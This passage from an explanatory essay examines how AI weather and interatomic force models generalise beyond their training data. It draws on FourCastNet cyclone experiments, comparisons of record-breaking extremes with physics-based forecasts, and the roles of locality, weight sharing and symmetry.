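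*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current generators reproduce regularities such as falling and colliding but "do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints". This finding is weaker than the one from the simulated balls, where the researchers knew exactly which speeds and sizes the training clips contained. Unless the developer of a commercial generator discloses its training videos, outsiders can't tell which test scenes are out of distribution.

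## What happens in physical models with very many inputs?

AI weather models have far more inputs than the models of orbits and oscillators. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used one called FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet describes the atmosphere with 20 variables at every point of a global quarter-degree grid. The grid has about a million points, so the model has about 21 million inputs. It predicts the same 21 million values six hours ahead, and repeating the step gives a forecast for several days.

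The training data run from 1979 to 2015, which is about 54,000 states at six-hour intervals. These states span at most 54,000 directions, so the data would leave more than 20 million weights undetermined for each number that an unrestricted linear rule predicts. AI weather models make useful forecasts even though this count suggests they shouldn't.

In practice, AI weather models often beat the best physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company's forecasts can give an extra day of warning. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent AI models on 178 tropical cyclones (also called hurricanes and typhoons). The two in operational use outperformed the leading physics-based system by a larger relative margin near the cyclones than across the globe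 as a whole.

### One small rule in many places

The figure of 20 million free weights is for a model in which any input may affect any output. Over a short time, the weather at a point depends only on the weather nearby, so most of those weights can be set to zero (locality). The same physical laws hold everywhere, so a model can use the same weights at every point (weight sharing). And if rotating or reflecting the initial state only rotates or reflects the outcome in the same way, some of the remaining weights must be equal (symmetry).

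The table applies these restrictions to a linear rule on FourCastNet's grid. The neighbourhood is a point and the eight points around it, each with 20 variables, which gives 9 × 20 = 180 numbers. The last row treats every variable as having no direction, like temperature, so the four nearest neighbours share weights and so do the four diagonal ones.

| Restrictions | Weights in total | Weights behind each predicted number | Training examples for those weights |
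|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 × 10¹⁴ | 21 million | 54,000 |
| Locality | 3.7 billion | 180 | 54,000 |
| Locality and sharing | 3,600 | 180 | 56 billion |
| Locality, sharing and symmetry | 1,200 | 60 | 56 billion |

Locality alone gives each small rule far more examples than weights. Sharing weights between points also lets events in one place determine the rule for another. Suppose the training data contain violent storms in the Pacific but none in the Atlantic. The Pacific storms determine how Atlantic points respond to such a storm if all points share their weights, but not if each point has its own.

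With both restrictions, each predicted number depends on only 180 of the 21 million inputs, so it follows a sparse rule in Aaronson and colleagues' sense. The important comparison is then between small neighbourhoods in training and at test time. The whole atmosphere practically never repeats a state, but one small patch may closely resemble another from a different place or decade.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefits. Neighbouring points have similar weather, so the 56 billion examples contain much less information than the same number of independent ones. A 30-metre-per-second wind travels 650 kilometres in six hours, so a realistic neighbourhood is much wider than three points. The Earth's rotation also breaks the mirror symmetry. FourCastNet, a kind of Transformer, applies the same weights to every patch of the map but can also combine information from distant patches.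 Its inputs implicitly indicate each patch's location, so it could still learn different rules for different oceans.

### Removing the strongest storms

Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They measured a storm's strength by its sea-level air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms. They prepared five training sets and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. The test set was 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 5, the highest class.

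| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| All data | Storms intensified, though not quite enough |
| A random quarter removed, strong tropical storms kept | About the same |
| Every state with tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed (roughly Category 3 to 5) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| The same, but only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic | Storms in that basin intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

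The networks trained without strong tropical storms did worst when a forecast began with one. They predicted that the storm would weaken towards the pressures in their training data. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation became unstable and broke down. Yet these networks matched the others on global weather, storm paths and the strength of weaker storms, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

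The training data for these networks included low pressures, because storms outside the tropics often fell below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw it from condensing water vapour, and the relation between pressure and wind differs between the two. Each variable could therefore be within its training range while the combination was new, and the sparse theorem doesn't cover that kind of shift.

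The result for single basins is what we would expect from weight sharing, though Sun and colleagues found it surprising because the inputs contain information about location. The transfer was incomplete, since networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms matched the fully trained ones on only 3 of the 13 test storms there. That basin accounts for about 51% of the strong storms, so these networks also had only about half as many strong storms to learn from, which may explain the difference.

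Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law: above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone should balance the pressure difference that pulls air towards its centre. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the fully trained networks' forecasts broke this balance about as badly as those of the networks trained without strong storms. So failing to learn the law can't explain why only the second group failed, and, as with the orbit network, accurate forecasts didn't require it.

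The experiment used one fairly old model and one kind of event, because each network took about a week to train on four processors. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that another AI model, Pangu-Weather, also had trouble with rare behaviour. It predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly.

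### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first posted in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues compared three existing AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They tested the models over land, excluding Antarctica, and counted an event as a record if it was more extreme than every value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017.

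Across all weather in 2020, every AI model beat HRES on wind at nearly all forecast lengths, and all but Pangu-Weather beat it on temperature at most of them. But on record heat, cold and wind, HRES was almost always better. The AI models' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data.

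Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that a perfect forecaster could show the same pattern. The AI models learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose everything known two days ahead implies an average of 38 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and the record is 40. The best single forecast is then 38. When the temperature passes 40, it averages about 41, so the forecast looks 3 degrees too low. When it passes 42, the forecast looks 4.7 degrees too low. The shortfall grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though nothing caps the forecast. HRES avoids this problem because it simulates one possible future rather than an average.

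The results also depend on which estimate of the actual weather the forecasts are scored against. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that the models had trained on, and HRES against the estimate of current weather that its forecasts start from. Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the models against both. The table gives the models' typical (root-mean-square) errors for two-day forecasts of record-breaking weather in 2020, in degrees for temperature and metres per second for wind.

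| Model | Heat, ERA5 | Heat, HRES estimate | Cold, ERA5 | Cold, HRES estimate | Wind, ERA5 | Wind, HRES estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 2.26 | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| Fuxi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For temperature, each kind of model outperforms the other when tested against its own reference data, but for wind, HRES performs better against both references. The case against these AI models is therefore strongest for wind.

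Zhang and colleagues had already tested a version of GraphCast adapted to the HRES estimates. They scored it and HRES against those estimates, and HRES was still better on records. HRES was also better when they kept only the cases where both models forecast a record, which avoids selecting cases by their outcome. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues made this second comparison with the standard AI models, which model was better for heat again depended on the reference. The evidence for a general cap on temperature forecasts is therefore weak.

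Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who wasn't involved in the work, told Tandon (2026) in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* that the three AI models were an "older generation". Newer ones produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures, so they can give a record some probability even when the average stays below it. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of these with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, using 2022 weather over land. Their score covers only the part of each forecast beyond the old record, and it penalises both false alarms and missed records. At two days, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold. At ten days, the advantage shrank to between 2% and 17%. For wind at two days, three scored better and the fourth scored 29% worse.

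For heat far beyond the record (by two standard deviations of a month's yearly maximum), the advantage at two days rose to between 55% and 62%. This is weak evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 such cases occurred, counting each grid point and time separately. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, as the physics-based ensemble had predicted about eight times too many cases. On the 28 that occurred, one of the best AI models, WeatherNext 2, had an error 18% larger than the ensemble's. Cold offers better evidence, because there were 203 equally extreme cases and WeatherNext 2's average penalty on them was about half the ensemble's.

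Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, counted the heat records that were hotter than every forecast in an ensemble. The physics-based ensemble missed 39% to 45% of records, depending on the length of the forecast, while two AI ensembles missed 9% to 21%. A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based figure to between 9% and 16%, so many of its misses came from errors that are easy to adjust for. Even after correction, the physics-based ensemble gave less accurate probabilities for records than the AI models did.

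These results are compatible with the cyclone experiment because the two tests differ in what was new to the model. A temperature that breaks the March record in one city may be ordinary in a city farther south. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, a model trained on the whole globe may have seen similar conditions elsewhere, so a local record need not lie outside the range of a rule shared across locations. Sun and colleagues' strictest training set left out strong tropical storms everywhere, so the model had no examples of them from other regions.

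### A warmer climate

Global warming is a harder test, because some conditions will eventually have no past examples in any region. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) distinguishes forecasting a rare event from predicting how the climate responds to influences that nobody has yet observed. Greenhouse gas levels act like the control parameters of simpler systems. They hardly change during a short forecast, and the starting temperatures already reflect much of their effect. A projection over decades has to correctly predict how the climate responds as they change.

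Sun and colleagues cite work by Rackow and others in which the short-term skill of AI weather models stayed relatively robust under a changed climate. In longer runs, however, *WIND* (2026), which cites the same work, reports that models starting from a warmer state drift back towards the climate of their training data. This resembles the cyclone forecasts in which an unfamiliar storm weakened.

*WIND* prevented the drift by steering its model at every step to keep average temperature and moisture at chosen values. The steered run stayed warm, and an unsteered run from the same start served as the comparison. The method may help to explore how local weather would behave in a warmer world, but it can't test whether the model would predict the warming, because the steering supplies it.

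### Forces between atoms

Models of the forces between atoms use locality, sharing and symmetry more strictly than weather models do. One of the datasets Zeni and colleagues studied contains 1,000 arrangements of liquid water, each with 192 atoms and therefore 576 coordinates. A general quadratic function of 576 coordinates has 166,753 coefficients, far too many to determine from 1,000 energies.

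The models never use those coordinates directly. They describe each atom by a list of numbers computed from the distances and angles to its neighbours, ignoring everything beyond a cutoff radius. For copper the cutoff was 3.9 ångströms, about one and a half times the distance between adjacent atoms. In the simplest kind of model, the total energy is

E = Σ w·q_i

where q_i is the list for atom i and w is a set of weights that all the atoms share. The forces follow from how E changes when an atom moves.

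One of the descriptions of water uses roughly 30 numbers per atom. A linear model with one set of weights for hydrogen and another for oxygen has about 60 weights, however many atoms the sample contains. With separate weights for each of the 192 atoms, it would have about 5,800, and more for a larger sample. Sharing weights between atoms of the same element also turns 1,000 arrangements into 192,000 examples of an atom's surroundings, each with a three-component force.

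Symmetry removes another kind of unfamiliar input. Rotating a crystal may change all of its coordinates, but the distances and angles stay the same. A model based on distances and angles therefore gives the same energy in every orientation, even if the training data included no rotated crystals, whereas a model based on coordinates would need examples in many orientations.

This helps to explain how a model trained on liquid water can be accurate for ice, as earlier work cited by Zeni and colleagues reports, even though nearly every test point lies outside the convex hull of the training data. The arrangement as a whole is new, but the surroundings of individual atoms may resemble ones in the training data. The exact copies in another of Zeni and colleagues' datasets arose in the same way, since an atom deep inside a crystal, for example, can have the same surroundings as an atom in a structure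 with a surface.

The link they found between sparse training data and larger errors held even for the mild shift in their gold cluster, where they trained models at one temperature and tested them at four others, between 50 and 400 kelvin. Models trained on different subsets of the data also disagreed more where examples were sparse, so a user could check either data sparsity or model disagreement to identify unreliable predictions.

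The restrictions can fail too. If electrical forces act beyond the cutoff, the model can't represent them, just as a robot model without position as an input couldn't represent a patch of carpet. An element absent from the training data is a frozen input, and no amount of data on water determines how sodium behaves. Sharing also repeats errors across atoms, so an error of 0.001 electronvolts per atom, always in the same direction, adds up to 1 electronvolt in a sample of 1,000 atoms.

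### Number of inputs, range or density?

Because all 25 of Sun and colleagues' networks had the same 21 million inputs, the number of inputs can't explain why some forecast Category 5 storms and others didn't. That depended on whether the training data contained similar storms anywhere, which is a question about the range of the small rule. Removing a random quarter of the data had little effect, so the total amount of data wasn't decisive either.

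The density of training examples explains some of the remaining variation. Errors rose gradually as examples became sparser in the gold cluster, and Pangu-Weather had difficulty with sudden turns although its training data presumably included a few. Range and density are hard to separate, since density is zero outside the range. Both also have to be measured on the right inputs. A Category 5 storm's pressure was well within the range of one network's training data, but its combination of pressure, wind and moisture was not, because the only training storms that deep were in the mid-latitudes.

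These studies don't show that the number of inputs is harmless, because none of them changed it while keeping everything else fixed. ArchesWeatherGen uses a grid spacing of 1.5 degrees and GenCast-mini uses 1 degree, which gives GenCast-mini more than twice as many grid points. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' tests against ERA5, ArchesWeatherGen forecast records better two days ahead, especially for wind. But the two models also differ in design, ensemble size and training period, and a finer grid adds real detail as well as inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues added inputs without adding detail by enlarging photographs with copied pixels. The equivalent for weather would be to train the same network on the same storms at several grid sizes, with the finer grids made only by copying values from the coarsest.
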